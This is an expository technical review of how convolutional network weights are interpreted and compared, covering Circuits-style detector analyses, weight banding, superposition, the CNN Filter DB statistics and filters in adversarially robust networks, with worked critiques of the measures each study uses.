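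Voss and colleagues show this arrangement by cutting the full kernel in the other direction. A 5×5 full kernel with 500 input channels is usually cut into 500 slices of 25 weights, but it can also be cut into 25 lists of 500 weights, one for each position. Each list describes the mixture of input channels that excites the output from that position. Feature visualisation can produce an image for each mixture, giving a 5×5 grid of images. For the car channel, the grid shows window features above wheel features. The method works less well when one position responds to several very different things, because a single image has to represent all of them.

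The same kind of spatial arrangement appears in a circuit for dog heads that spans four layers. The network has separate channels for heads facing left and heads facing right, and the two pathways inhibit each other before a later channel combines them. Olah and colleagues found that a head excites the channels for a head with a neck only when it is on the correct side. Where the pathways combine, the positive weights extend from the centre in a different direction for each orientation, so that the snouts meet at the same point.

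### Many slices, two factors

*High-Low Frequency Detectors* (2021) describes fifteen channels in mixed3a that respond to fine texture on one side and smoothness on the other. "Frequency" here means how rapidly an image varies from pixel to pixel. Photographs that activate these channels often show a detailed object against a blurred background, such as the small feathers on a hummingbird's head, but a watermark's text can also activate them. In artificial images that varied the border's orientation and the ratio of the two frequencies, each detector responded to a limited range of orientations, and together the detectors covered all 360 degrees.

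Most of the slices from conv2d2 to one of these detectors, channel 110, fall into two groups. One group is positive on the left and negative on the right, and the other is the reverse. In each column the weights follow a 1-2-1 pattern from top to bottom, which the article compares to the Sobel filter, a classic edge detector with rows (−1, 0, 1), (−2, 0, 2) and (−1, 0, 1). But the input channels respond to texture, with fine patterns in one group and coarse patterns in the other, so a person sorting the slices by shape alone would misclassify them all as edges. The same two groups of channels feed all the detectors, with the weights rotated to match each orientation.

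A simplified version shows how the two groups work together. Let channel F hold the amount of fine texture and channel S the amount of smoothness, and give a detector the slice −E for F and E for S, where every row of E is (−1, 0, 1). In a patch with texture on the left and a smooth surface on the right, let F have rows (1, ½, 0) and S have rows (0, ½, 1). Each slice contributes 3, for a total of 6. At an edge between a bright smooth wall and a dark smooth wall, F is 0 everywhere and S is 1 everywhere, so the total is 0. E and −E cancelled when their input channels were copies of each other. Here they reinforce each other, because:

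(−E) * F + E * S = E * (S − F)

To check that the two groups were real, the researchers used a one-sided non-negative matrix factorisation, or one-sided NMF. The method approximates every slice as a mixture of a few grids:

W_{o,i} ≈ Σ_r c_{r,i} · G_{o,r}

Each factor r has a list of numbers c_{r,i}, one for each input channel i, and a grid G_{o,r} for each output channel o. The method is "one-sided" because only the list numbers must be zero or positive, while grid weights can have either sign. With six detectors, n input channels and two factors, 6n slices reduce to 12 grids and two lists of n numbers. PCA on pooled slices also finds a few grids that can rebuild the rest, but it discards the channel labels. One-sided NMF keeps them in the lists, so it can group channels by their role in a set of detectors.

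In the first list, the five largest weights, from 0.93 to 0.55, are for channels that respond to fine texture. In the second, the largest weights, from 0.44 to 0.34, are for channels that respond to smooth or coarse patterns. The researchers then measured how each mixture of channels responded to artificial textures. Orientation had little effect on either response, and the first mixture responded to high frequencies and the second to low frequencies, as expected. The grids for the two factors were close to negatives of each other. A factorisation against conv2d1, one layer further back, also gave a high-frequency and a low-frequency factor.

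Part of this neatness may come from the architecture. A bottleneck lies between conv2d2 and mixed3a, and *High-Low Frequency Detectors* points out that a pointwise step followed by a 3×3 step already has nearly the form of the factorisation. But the researchers found similar factors in AlexNet and in versions of InceptionV3 and ResNet that had no such bottleneck, so the architecture cannot be the whole explanation.

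The labels are also slightly oversimplified. The high-frequency factor responds a little to bright green and magenta too. Channel 181 in conv2d2 detects texture contrast and already has its own spatial layout. If a high-low detector used that layout, the slice between them should be a solid positive stripe down the middle. Instead, the slice follows the high-frequency pattern, perhaps with a slight positive bias, as if the channel were just another detector of fine texture.

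### A full kernel in three colours

With one-sided NMF, full kernels from deep layers can also be displayed in colour, like first-layer kernels. For a single output channel, the method reduces the input channels to three factors and assigns one colour to each factor's grid, producing one small colour image per full kernel, however many slices it contains.

A colour may stand for different mixtures of channels in different kernels, and the order of the factors is arbitrary. Voss and colleagues recommend the images mainly as a quick check that a layer has learned orderly spatial patterns, since the images show very little about what the weights do in the network as a whole.

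Even so, the images revealed a pattern that the researchers at first took for a bug. In the last convolution layers of many networks, nearly every full kernel consists of horizontal stripes. The weights hardly change from left to right but differ from top to bottom, although no individual weight is unusual. Petrov, Voss and colleagues (2021), in *Weight Banding*, found the stripes in InceptionV1, ResNet50 and VGG19, but not in AlexNet.

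The researchers suspected global average pooling, a step after the last convolution that averages each channel over all positions and leaves one number per channel. Any information about where something was in the photograph disappears at that point, unless the convolutions have already built it into the channels. To test the idea, they trained a simplified network on ImageNet and changed one thing at a time:

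- Turning all the images by 90 degrees turned the stripes by 90 degrees. The stripes therefore come from the photographs, in which up and down differ more consistently than left and right, and not from a fault in the code.
- Removing the pooling, so that the final classifier received every position separately, removed the stripes. It also gave the classifier 49 times as many weights, and the network overfitted its training images.
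- Pooling only from left to right, which preserves vertical position, removed the stripes from the last layer, but clear stripes appeared in the layer before it. The researchers had not expected this.

They then trained InceptionV1, ResNet50 and VGG19 from scratch with the first two changes. Rotation had the same effect in all three. Removing the pooling eliminated the stripes in InceptionV1 and ResNet50 but not in VGG19, so pooling can't be the only cause.

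Banding is an exception to the need for channel labels. A reader can see the stripes, and learn from the rotated images that they reflect vertical position, without knowing what any input channel represents. Banding should also be visible in slices with no channel information, because if the three grids of a kernel are striped, every slice they approximate is striped too. A 3×3 slice with constant rows has only three free numbers instead of nine, so PCA on such a layer would find nearly all the variance in three directions. Channel names would still be needed to identify which features the network needs to locate vertically.

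### Multiplying through several layers

The product of a bottleneck and the convolution after it is a simple case of what *Visualizing Weights* calls expanded weights. In general, these describe the connection between channels several layers apart as if there were no nonlinearity between them. For two successive layers with slices V_{j,i} and W_{o,j}, the expanded slice is:

U_{o,i}(c) = Σ_j Σ_{a+b=c} W_{o,j}(a) · V_{j,i}(b)

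Here a, b and c are grid positions counted from the centre. Two 3×3 layers give a 5×5 expanded slice. In practice, the researchers replace each nonlinear step with the closest linear one and compute a gradient, which measures how much the output channel changes when an earlier activation changes slightly. In a linear network, this gradient equals the product of the weights.

Expansion can make a channel easier to interpret. Channel 208 of mixed3b responds to patches with a black-and-white centre, and its strongest inputs are five channels in mixed3a that distinguish black and white from colour. Their overall effect isn't obvious from their individual slices. The expanded weights from conv2d2, one layer further back, show that the five together detect an absence of colour in the centre. Across more layers, expanded slices often form smooth shapes that resemble drawings of electron orbitals.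 Voss and colleagues say this smoothness is typical, but they don't know how to interpret it.

The method can also mislead, as with the boundary detectors mentioned earlier, whose expanded weights nearly vanish despite a strong influence. One of them, channel 345 of mixed3b, responds to vertical boundaries between objects, and high-low frequency detectors are among its inputs. It makes no difference to it which side has the fine texture, so detectors for both directions excite it, through positive weights along a vertical line. Let t_L and t_R be the amounts of fine texture on the left and right. In simplified form, the two detectors compute ReLU(t_L − t_R) and ReLU(t_R − t_L), and the boundary detector adds them:

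ReLU(t_L − t_R) + ReLU(t_R − t_L) = |t_L − t_R|

The sum is 1 when texture is only on the left (t_L = 1, t_R = 0) or only on the right (t_L = 0, t_R = 1). Without the ReLUs, the formula becomes (t_L − t_R) + (t_R − t_L), which is 0 for every image.

Three possible remedies keep the nonlinearity but require images. One could look for the image that maximizes the earlier channel's effect on the later one, compute the gradient for one photograph, or collect gradients over many photographs and sort them into typical cases.

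### Where labels fall short

Some channels can't be given a single label. One in mixed4e responds to cat faces, cat legs and the fronts of cars, and feature visualisation shows eyes, whiskers, fur and shiny metal rather than a shared feature. Olah and colleagues call such channels polysemantic. If a channel with five meanings feeds another with five meanings, the slice between them represents 25 connections, and its weights can't be divided among them.

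The car feature has this problem one layer later, where the network spreads it over several channels that mainly respond to dogs and keeps no pure car channel. Olah and colleagues call this superposition and suggest that it saves channels, since later layers can still separate the two features as long as cars and dogs seldom appear together. A slice that acts on one of these channels transmits evidence about dogs in one photograph and about cars in another.

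Factorisation does not reliably separate channels with different meanings. When applied to a boundary detector, basic NMF puts high-to-low and low-to-high frequency detectors into the same factor. Factors also combine channels, whereas the network applies ReLU to each channel separately, so it is harder to work out when a factor is active. And because each output channel gets its own factors, they have to be translated back into channels to describe a whole layer.

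Choosing the largest weights leaves out a long tail of small ones. Voss and colleagues write that they don't know how much of the computation these small weights contain, and that polysemantic channels suggest they could be important. The ranking is also partly arbitrary because of rescaling symmetry, since it depends on the scale of each channel. Ranking by weight times typical activation would avoid this dependence on scale.

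Researchers at the AI company Anthropic have since studied a related problem outside vision. Olah, Turner and Conerly (2025) argue in *A Toy Model of Interference Weights* that when a network stores features in superposition, the weights between them overlap as well. Some connections are then by-products of this overlap that don't help the network's performance or make it worse. They present this as a preliminary finding from toy models, held with low confidence. Turner, Wu and Batson (2026) found such a weight in a trained one-layer model, described in *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model*. The largest direct weight from the text fragment "IN" favours "utions" as the next fragment, although "utions" never follows "IN" in the training text. Removing the 70% of connections with the least effect on the output raised the model's loss by only about 0.01 nats. Text fragments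 have no hidden meaning, so this connection was misleading even with both ends correctly labelled. Neither note tests whether strong slices between labelled image channels are ever by-products of this kind.

The vision examples are also hand-picked. Olah and colleagues say that thousands of hours of studying individual neurons convinced them that most are understandable, but examples chosen because they could be explained can't show what share of slices is readable. They call their evidence that the same features form in other networks "anecdotal". The curve and high-low frequency detectors, which are the most tested, lie only about a third of the way through InceptionV1. The car and dog examples come from deeper layers and have been tested less. For the last layers, the main finding is the banding, which involves no channel labels.

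## The database of 1.4 billion slices

The Circuits researchers studied a small number of slices closely and labelled the input and output channels that each one connects. For *CNN Filter DB*, Gavrikov and Keuper collected 1,464,797,156 slices of size 3×3 from 21,436 layers of 647 networks and compared them in bulk, without examining what any channel responds to.

People with few training images usually take a network that someone else has pre-trained on a large dataset and fine-tune it, which means training it a little further on their own images. To choose a good starting network, they have to judge how much its training images differ from their own. Gavrikov and Keuper proposed comparing slices instead of images to help with this choice, assuming that the weights reflect the images the network was trained on.

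### What the pool contains

The networks cover 11 tasks, including classification, image generation and depth estimation. Their training data come from 71 datasets, which the authors sorted by hand into 16 visual categories such as faces, x-rays and seismic images. More than half of the networks (355) are ImageNet classifiers. The authors also trained some networks themselves on small, easy images, including the 32×32 photographs of CIFAR-10 and the handwritten digits of MNIST, to see what happens to slices when a network is much larger than its task requires.

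The database includes only 3×3 convolutions, which excludes pointwise layers and the 7×7 first layer of a standard ResNet. The paper doesn't specify whether depthwise layers are included, but its list of models shows that they are. MobileNetV2 contributes 7,232 slices. Its first layer, a standard convolution from 3 channels to 32, accounts for 96, and the remaining 7,136 exactly match the number in its depthwise layers. The database therefore mixes depthwise slices with standard ones, even though they have different roles.

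Thirteen very wide ResNets make up 2% of the database's networks but contribute 27% of its slices. The largest has about 46 million slices, more than 6,000 times as many as MobileNetV2. All thirteen classify CIFAR images and come from a public ranking of networks that resist deliberately altered images. The authors built a separate dataset, *CNN-Filter-DB-Robust* (2022), for networks with this resistance.

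### Comparing two pools

Gavrikov and Keuper normalise each slice by its largest weight and use PCA to describe it by nine coefficients, one for each direction. For each direction, they sort a pool's coefficients into a histogram with 70 bins. If P_j and Q_j are the histograms of two pools along direction j, and a_j is that direction's share of the variance, the shift between the pools is:

D = Σ_j a_j · Σ_x (P_j(x) − Q_j(x)) · log(P_j(x) / Q_j(x))

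The inner sum equals the Kullback–Leibler divergence from P_j to Q_j plus the divergence from Q_j to P_j, so the order of the pools doesn't matter. A small minimum value in every bin prevents division by zero.

D has no natural unit, but two-bin histograms give a sense of its size. If one pool splits 50–50 between the bins and the other 51–49, the inner sum is 0.0004 with natural logarithms. Replacing the 51–49 split with 58–42 gives 0.026, and replacing it with 90–10 gives 0.88. The shift along the first direction, averaged over all pairs of networks in the database, is 0.90, so individual networks can differ greatly.

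Besides discarding the channels, D discards how the coefficients combine, because it treats each direction separately. Suppose two of the directions are the vertical edge E from the earlier examples and T, a horizontal edge with rows (−1, −1, −1), (0, 0, 0) and (1, 1, 1). One pool contains equal numbers of E + T and −E − T, which are edges along one diagonal. The other contains equal numbers of E − T and T − E, which are edges along the other diagonal. In both pools, half the coefficients in each direction are positive and half are negative, all of the same size, so D is zero even though the pools have no shape in common.

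Normalisation also makes a slice of noise with weights around 0.0001 as large as a clear edge, and D counts both equally.

### Measuring sparsity and variety

Two other measures describe a single layer. The sparsity share S is the fraction of its slices whose nine weights all lie between −ε₀ and ε₀, where ε₀ is a small threshold. The filter variance entropy H measures how evenly the variance is spread over the nine PCA directions:

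H = −Σ_j a_j · log₁₀ a_j

H ranges from 0, when all the slices are multiples of one grid, to log₁₀ 9 (about 0.954), when every direction has a share of one ninth. The value 10^H is easier to interpret because it is the number of equally strong directions that would give the same entropy. An H of 0.69 corresponds to about 4.9 directions and an H of 0.5 to about 3.2.

A high H can mean that a layer is still random. To set a threshold, the authors drew pools of slices from a normal distribution, 1,000 times for each of 21 pool sizes, and fitted a curve to the lowest H at each size. They call any layer above the curve random. The curve levels off at about 0.95 for large layers.

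The paper gives no value for ε₀. Its software package, *torchconvquality* on PyPI, which computes both measures, uses 1% of the largest weight in the layer by default. A threshold relative to the layer makes sense because weights generally get smaller with depth. *An Empirical Investigation of Model-to-Model Distribution Shifts in Trained Convolutional Filters* (Gavrikov and Keuper, 2022), an earlier version of the survey with 391 networks, reports this decrease. But one outlier can distort a relative threshold. If a single slice has a weight of 5 and no other weight exceeds 0.04, the threshold is 0.05 and nearly every slice counts as empty.

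Neither S nor H uses normalised slices. The supplement mentions rescaling only for the experiments on shifts, and the paper introduces it after the results for S and H. S has to use the original weights, since normalisation would enlarge the small slices it is meant to count. For H, however, the original weights are a problem because large slices contribute more variance than small ones.

Suppose half the slices in a layer are E or −E and the other half are T or −T, with both signs equally common. Two directions each hold half the variance, so H is log₁₀ 2, or 0.30. Now suppose the T slices act on different input channels from the E slices, and we make those channels ten times larger and the T slices ten times smaller. The network still computes the same function, by rescaling symmetry, but E now holds 99% of the variance and H falls to 0.02. If we normalised each slice first, H would stay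 at 0.30.

### Are the slices redundant?

S averages 0.12 over all layers but varies widely. In 56.5% of layers, fewer than 1% of slices are near zero, while in 9.9% of layers more than half are. The average H is 0.69, and it falls from 0.75 to 0.5 with depth. The networks trained on CIFAR have more near-zero slices than the ImageNet classifiers, and in some of their deep layers H is close to 0.

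The comparison between CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 is well controlled. Both datasets contain 60,000 images of the same size, and the authors used the same networks and settings for both, but CIFAR-100 has ten times as many classes. The networks trained on the easier CIFAR-10 have more near-zero slices and lower H. Many of these networks are also probably larger than they need to be. On CIFAR-10, ResNet-9 reached 94.8% validation accuracy with 729,280 slices, and ResNet-152 reached 93.5% with about 3.3 million.

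The comparison with ImageNet classifiers is weaker because Gavrikov and Keuper trained their CIFAR networks with a weight decay of 0.01, a hundred times the value He and colleagues used for the original ResNets. Weight decay shrinks weights that contribute little to the task, so some of the extra near-zero slices may come from this setting. Gavrikov and Keuper also suspect that regularisation, which includes weight decay, contributes.

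The paper argues that near-zero slices carry no vital information and can be discarded. This is probably true of most such slices, but it depends on the scale of the input channels, as rescaling symmetry shows, and on how many slices there are. If 512 slices each contribute 0.01 with the same sign, they add up to 5.12. Setting the near-zero slices to zero and measuring the network's accuracy would test the claim directly, but the paper includes no pruning experiments.

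The argument about low H needs a larger correction. According to the paper, slices with similar shapes are redundant because they produce similar maps at different scales. That would be true if they all acted on the same channel. Suppose instead that every slice in a layer is a multiple of one grid G, so that W_{o,i} = c_{o,i} · G. Then:

Y_o = Σ_i c_{o,i} · (G * X_i)

The layer applies G to every input channel and combines the results with a pointwise convolution. With 512 input and 512 output channels, we can store it as 262,144 multipliers plus the nine weights of G, instead of 2,359,296 weights. But the multipliers may all be different and all necessary, and none of the output channels has to resemble another. Low H therefore means that the layer needs few spatial patterns, which is useful for compressing it, but not that it has more channels than it needs.

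### ResNet-18, layer by layer

The PyPI page gives S and H for the sixteen 3×3 layers of a ResNet-18 trained on ImageNet. These layers form four stages of four layers each. The slice counts follow from the numbers of channels:

| Stage | Slices | Share of all slices | Average H of its layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 16,384 | 1.3% | 0.86 |
| 2 | 57,344 | 4.7% | 0.87 |
| 3 | 229,376 | 18.8% | 0.75 |
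| 4 | 917,504 | 75.2% | 0.59 |

The last stage of ResNet-18 holds 917,504 of the network's 1,220,608 slices, so a statistic computed from all of them mainly describes the last four layers and is hardly affected by the first stage. The average H is 0.77 if every layer counts equally, but 0.63 if every slice does. The survey weights layers equally when it averages S and H, so a depthwise layer with 32 slices counts as much as a standard layer with 262,144. It weights slices equally for D and the PCA of the full pool, which gives the standard layer about 8,000 times as much influence.

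H is only 0.22 in the last layer, which is possible only if one direction accounts for at least 80% of the variance. The global average pooling that follows could explain this. Apart from effects at the borders, averaging W * X over all positions gives the sum of the slice's nine weights times the average of X, so the arrangement of the weights within the slice makes no difference. A ReLU comes before the pooling and breaks this equality, so the explanation is only a guess. It would fit the *Weight Banding* experiments, in which pooling also affected the shapes in the last layer.

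The largest S in ResNet-18 is in the first 3×3 layer, where 513 of the 4,096 slices (12.5%) are near zero. The layer has 64 input and 64 output channels, so eight unused channels, which could be removed outright, would account for 512 of these slices. But S would be the same if the near-zero slices were scattered across the layer, and then no channel could be removed.

### Retraining the same network

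Gavrikov and Keuper trained ResNet-9 on CIFAR-10 ten times from different random starts. The networks reached validation accuracies between 94.6% and 94.9%. The shifts between their pools were below 0.00053, so the mix of shapes was almost identical each time, even though the order of the channels is arbitrary. This is good evidence that a pool reflects the architecture, the data and the training settings, and depends little on the random start.

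For MobileNetV2, the shift between repeated runs was larger, up to 0.026. The authors suggest that skip connections, which add a layer's input to its output, make it easier for ResNets to reach similar solutions, but MobileNetV2 has them too. The number of slices could explain the difference more simply.

Two samples from the same distribution have slightly different histograms. With n independent slices in each pool and K well-filled bins, chance alone gives an average shift, D, of about 2(K − 1)/n, or 138/n for 70 bins. This is about 0.0002 for ResNet-9, which has 729,280 slices, and about 0.019 for MobileNetV2, which has 7,232. The MobileNetV2 figure is most of the reported maximum. These estimates are rough, because slices from one network aren't independent and some bins are nearly empty, but they suggest that MobileNetV2 may be almost as reproducible as ResNet-9.

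### A circle of edges

Four years earlier, Brüel Gabrielsson and Carlsson (2018), in *Exposition and Interpretation of the Topology of Neural Networks*, had also treated slices as points and looked for the shape of the cloud. *Topological Data Analysis for Neural Network Analysis* (2023), a survey of the field, counts this line of work among the early attempts to apply such methods inside neural networks. The researchers subtracted each slice's mean, scaled the slices to a common size and kept only those with many close neighbours. In layers 2 to 12 of VGG16, the remaining slices lay mainly along a circle:

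cos θ · E + sin θ · T

As θ goes from 0 to 360 degrees, the edge makes one full turn. Independent random slices would scatter in all directions, so the circle is a real regularity. But the researchers kept only the densest 30% of slices in most layers, so the circle describes the most common shapes, not the whole layer. It also isn't universal. Another circle, which includes lines and less regular patterns, dominates layer 13 of VGG16 and already appears in layer 5 of the closely related VGG19. In either network, we can't tell from the circle what kind of feature a deep edge slice compares from one side to the other.

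### Tasks, image domains and pre-training

In the database, the pools for classification, segmentation, object detection and image generation are similar. Gavrikov and Keuper find this unsurprising, because networks for other tasks are typically built around a classification network. The shifts between most visual categories are also small, and within one family of networks trained for the same task they are negligible. They conclude that pre-training doesn't need to consider the target images, as long as the training set is large and varied enough.

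This may be good advice, but it doesn't follow from D. Two networks with identical pools have a D of zero but can compute entirely different functions, as the example of the exchanged slices showed.

An experiment by Brüel Gabrielsson and Carlsson comes close to a real example. They trained small networks to recognise the digits 0 to 9, using either MNIST or SVHN, a set of photographed house numbers. The first-layer slices formed the circle of edges in both cases. Yet the networks trained on MNIST classified only 11% of the SVHN images correctly, about the same as guessing, while those trained on SVHN classified 54% of the MNIST images correctly.

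The shapes weren't identical, and the researchers think the differences matter. On their measure of how clearly the slices form a loop, the SVHN networks scored 1.27 and the MNIST networks 1.10. Fixing the first layer to an ideal circle of edges raised the accuracy of MNIST networks on SVHN from 11% to 28%, while fixing it to random weights gave 12%. So first-layer shapes can affect transfer, but sharing the same general pattern of shapes didn't make the networks interchangeable. None of these tests included fine-tuning, so they don't show that pre-training on MNIST would be useless for SVHN.

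The fractal networks in the database pose the opposite problem. Their pool is an outlier, and Gavrikov and Keuper suspect that the shared PCA directions may not suit it. Yet to support their conclusion about pre-training, they also cite earlier work that successfully pre-trained networks on fractals. If pre-training on fractals works, an unusual pool doesn't rule out successful transfer, so D is a poor guide here too.

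This can be tested by pre-training the same architecture on several datasets, fine-tuning each network on the same target and comparing the results. Yosinski and colleagues ran similar transfer experiments in 2014 and found that features transferred less well when the two tasks were further apart, although even features from a distant task could be better than random ones. That result supports pre-training on unrelated images when nothing better is available, but not ignoring the target data.

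The similarity between tasks also depends on which networks are in the collection. With 391 networks, Gavrikov and Keuper reported larger shifts between tasks than between layers of different depths, even for related architectures trained on the same data. With 647 networks, they later described the shifts as mostly independent of the task. They used the same formula for D both times, but the pool grew from about 525 million slices to 1.46 billion.

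### Discriminators that look random

In a generative adversarial network (GAN), a generator produces images and a discriminator learns to distinguish them from real ones. The coefficients of the discriminators' slices in the database follow nearly the same bell curve in all nine directions, as those of random slices would. Gavrikov and Keuper interpret this as a sign that the discriminator is "confused" and can no longer tell real images from generated ones.

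The researchers base their reasoning on other networks, including a ResNet-9 that they saved every ten epochs during training. Its coefficients started with bell-shaped distributions in every direction. During training, the spread shrank along the minor directions but stayed about the same along the main ones. A pool that still looks random at the end could therefore mean that little training took place.

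But H and D only measure patterns among the nine weights within a slice, and training can also store information in how the weights vary across channels. Suppose a full kernel has 512 slices, or 4,608 weights, and each weight starts at a random value with standard deviation s. The target pattern is 4,608 activations, each randomly set to +1 or −1 (ignoring ReLU, which would remove the negative ones). Suppose training then adds s/10 to each weight whose activation is +1 and subtracts s/10 from each weight whose activation is −1.

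The kernel has learned to detect its target, but the variance of its weights has risen by only 1% and the pooled slices still look random. When the target pattern appears, the changes all push the output in the same direction and add 4,608 × s/10, or about 461s. The random starting weights typically contribute only about s√4,608, or 68s.

GAN training also makes an untrained discriminator unlikely. The generator learns from the discriminator's output, so if it produces convincing images, the discriminator must have provided useful information at some stage. If the generated images become indistinguishable from real ones, even a perfect discriminator can do no better than chance, so its uncertainty doesn't show whether its weights are random.

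A high H is still a useful warning sign. Gavrikov and Keuper used it to find networks whose trained weights had failed to load and removed them from the collection. But a high H needs a second check, such as running the network. For a discriminator, one could also shuffle the slices among channel pairs and see whether its outputs on real and generated images change systematically. Shuffling should destroy any learned information in the arrangement while leaving H the same.

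The package description is less cautious. According to the PyPI page, an H over 1 indicates a random layer, either before training or, in a GAN discriminator, at the end of training. With nine directions and the paper's base-10 logarithm, H cannot exceed 0.954, so no layer would meet that test. The page also recommends values around 0.9, which are already close to the limit for random weights.

### First and last layers

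Shifts between layers grow with the difference in depth, and the last tenth of a network has the most distinctive shapes. Gavrikov and Keuper compared individual classifiers at the same relative depth and found the largest shifts in the first and last layers. Object detectors differed mainly in the first layers, and segmentation networks mainly in the deeper ones.

The authors use the result for classifiers to question the common advice to freeze early layers during fine-tuning. That advice rests partly on the observation that early layers look alike in most networks. If early layers differ as much as late layers do, there seems to be less reason to freeze them.

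Sample size complicates the comparison. The first layer of VGG has 192 slices, and 138/192 is about 0.7. The approximation is poor with so few slices per bin, but it shows that chance alone could produce a large D. The figure for a last layer with 262,144 slices is 0.0005, so the large shifts in last layers are hard to attribute to chance, while those in first layers may be partly noise. In the earlier version of the survey, Gavrikov and Keuper mentioned too few samples as a possible cause of extreme shifts when they divided the slices by absolute depth. Comparing equal numbers of slices at every depth would show how much of the first-layer effect remains.

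Even if the effect remained, it wouldn't settle whether to freeze layers. Two networks can have different sets of edge detectors that serve a new task equally well, and only fine-tuning with and without frozen layers can show whether they do.

### The limitations the authors acknowledge

Gavrikov and Keuper note that their collection leans towards classifiers and natural images. Some groups also overlap, so an apparent effect of the images may come from the networks. For instance, all the handwriting networks belong to the group that they deliberately made too large, and the plants category contains only one network.

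They also warn that degenerated layers, their term for layers with too many near-zero slices, too few shapes or random weights, distort the comparisons. To measure this effect, they repeated the analysis without layers that met either of two conditions:

- H was above the random limit or less than 0.02 below it.
- H was below 0.5 and S was at least 0.14.

Gavrikov and Keuper found no clear relation between a group's share of degenerated layers and its average shift, and suggest that the thresholds may explain this. Without such a relation, it is hard to accept the paper's claim that most of the shifts come from degeneration. On their conference poster, they nevertheless state that, without degeneration, the distributions are mostly independent of task, visual category and depth.

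These limitations all concern which slices enter the pool, not the loss of the channels, which would remain even in a perfectly balanced collection. The authors do raise the issue in the instructions for their plotting tool, *torchconvview*, where they warn that a colour picture of a full kernel is meaningful only if its three input channels are red, green and blue.

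## Adversarially trained and medical-imaging networks: comparing groups of slices

Researchers can compare the slices of two groups of networks without knowing what any slice detects. If the groups differ only in their training, a consistent difference between their slices must come from the training. Gavrikov and Keuper made two such comparisons in 2022, one for networks that resist deliberately altered images and one for networks that analyse medical scans.

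### Robust and ordinary ImageNet classifiers

An attacker who knows a classifier's weights can often make it fail by changing the pixels of an image so slightly that people don't notice. Adversarial training means altering the training images in this way, within a fixed limit, and teaching the network to classify them correctly anyway. Ordinary training lowers the loss L, a measure of error, on each image x with label y. Adversarial training lowers the worst loss an attacker could cause:

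max L(x + δ, y), where no value in δ is larger than ε in size

For CIFAR images, the usual limit ε is 8/255, or 8 steps on the 0 to 255 scale for each colour value. Researchers call a network robust if it keeps much of its accuracy under such attacks.

Gavrikov and Keuper compared robust ImageNet classifiers with ordinary ones in their database of 1.4 billion slices. The robust networks had higher filter variance entropy H throughout and almost no near-zero slices in their deep layers, whereas the ordinary networks had some. But the researchers did not match the two groups by architecture. A group with more small networks could have fewer near-zero slices because small networks have less spare capacity.

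### Seventy-one robust networks and their counterparts

A follow-up, *Adversarial Robustness through the Lens of Convolutional Filters* (Gavrikov and Keuper, 2022), compares robust and ordinary networks that share an architecture. The researchers collected 71 robust networks with 13 architectures from RobustBench, a public ranking, and trained an ordinary counterpart for each architecture. The counterparts they trained on ImageNet performed poorly, so they replaced them with pretrained networks from a public library. The robust networks alone contain about 616 million 3×3 slices.

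The study again uses the share of near-zero slices S, the entropy H and the shift D, but it removes near-zero slices before calculating H and D. It also adds a measure called orthogonality. Let K_o be the full kernel of output channel o, scaled to length 1, and let C be the number of output channels:

O = 1 − Σ_{o≠p} |K_o · K_p| / (C(C − 1))

O is 1 if all the full kernels are mutually orthogonal and 0 if they are all multiples of one kernel. Unlike S, H and D, it compares weights that act on the same input channel, so it is not a pooled slice statistic. It is better evidence of redundancy than H, because two full kernels that are positive multiples of each other produce the same map up to a scale factor. However, O also counts K and −K as redundant, although after ReLU one may respond to dark-to-bright edges and the other to bright-to-dark edges.

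O also depends on the number of weights in each kernel. For random kernels with n weights, the average of |K_o · K_p| is about √(2/(πn)), so O is about 0.97 with 64 input channels (n = 576) and about 0.99 with 512 (n = 4,608). O therefore rises with depth even in an untrained network if the number of channels grows. Gavrikov and Keuper found that O rises almost steadily in robust networks until the last tenth of their depth, whereas in ordinary networks it eventually falls. The fall is more informative because random kernels would not produce it.

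### Where the slices differ

The main PCA directions were nearly the same in both groups, but the ordinary networks used them less evenly, with 67% of the variance in the first direction alone. The size of the shift depended strongly on the training images:

| Training images | Slices per network (average) | Ordinary networks: accuracy | Robust networks: accuracy | Robust networks: accuracy under attack | Shift D |
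|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 9.1 million | 92.2% | 86.9% | 56.7% | 0.55 |
| CIFAR-100 | 9.3 million | 72.7% | 62.2% | 29.0% | 0.16 |
| ImageNet | 2.0 million | 78.5% | 60.7% | 30.8% | 0.01 |

For a histogram with two bins, a D of 0.55 corresponds to a change from a 50–50 split to about 84–16, and a D of 0.01 to a change from the same split to 55–45. The ImageNet networks, where the original difference in S and H appeared, therefore have almost the same mix of shapes once the architectures match. The paired results for S and H on ImageNet were also less conclusive, which Gavrikov and Keuper attribute to the small sample and to ordinary networks that already scored well. Some of the original difference may have come from the architectures.

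On CIFAR, the robust networks had fewer near-zero slices, and their H started to fall later and fell less. D was largest in the last fifth of the layers and in the first layer. On ImageNet, D peaked in the eighth tenth of the depth and was minimal after that. The study excludes the ImageNet networks' first layers because they use larger grids.

In almost all the robust networks, many first-layer kernels compute only a weighted sum of each pixel's red, green and blue values, without using neighbouring pixels. Gavrikov and Keuper suggest that these kernels, followed by ReLU, act as thresholds that can remove small perturbations, which is a plausible explanation for the first-layer difference. Suppose a channel computes ReLU(x − 0.2) from brightness x, and an attacker can change x by 0.03. A pixel with a brightness of 0.1 gives 0 with or without the attack, but at 0.5 the attack changes the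 output by 0.03. When Gavrikov and Keuper plotted the activations for an image before and after an attack, the difference disappeared from some regions, such as the background or the cat.

*Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (2017) had already reported threshold kernels in robust networks, including one network whose first layer had only three nonzero kernels. Most second-layer slices in such a network act on empty channels and contribute at most a constant, whatever their shape, but pooled statistics would count them like any others.

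The interpretation of the last layers is less certain. In a sample from a WideResNet-34-10, slices from the normally trained network mostly looked like blurs, while those from the adversarially trained network had more varied shapes. Gavrikov and Keuper infer that the latter are more likely to perform complex transformations. But a full kernel at that depth combines 640 channels. Even if every slice blurs its channel, the kernel can respond to a complicated combination of features by weighting the channels differently.

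### What pairing by architecture controls

Two networks with the same architecture have layers of the same shapes, and therefore the same number of slices in each layer. A gap between them can't be due to a few very wide networks or to a difference in sampling error. This advantage is partly lost when the pairs are pooled into a robust group and an ordinary group. Suppose ten robust networks have architecture A and one has architecture B, each architecture has one ordinary counterpart, and every network has the same number of slices. A then supplies 91% of the robust slices but only 50% of the ordinary ones. Unless the ordinary networks are weighted to match, the pools could differ even if adversarial training had no effect on slices.

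Pairing also doesn't control for training settings. The robust networks came from about 30 sources, whose settings, such as weight decay and training length, may differ from those of the counterparts. Some of the robust networks were trained on additional images, but Gavrikov and Keuper trained the counterparts without any. Weight decay affects the number of near-zero slices, and a larger or more varied training set may too, so either could account for part of the gap in S.

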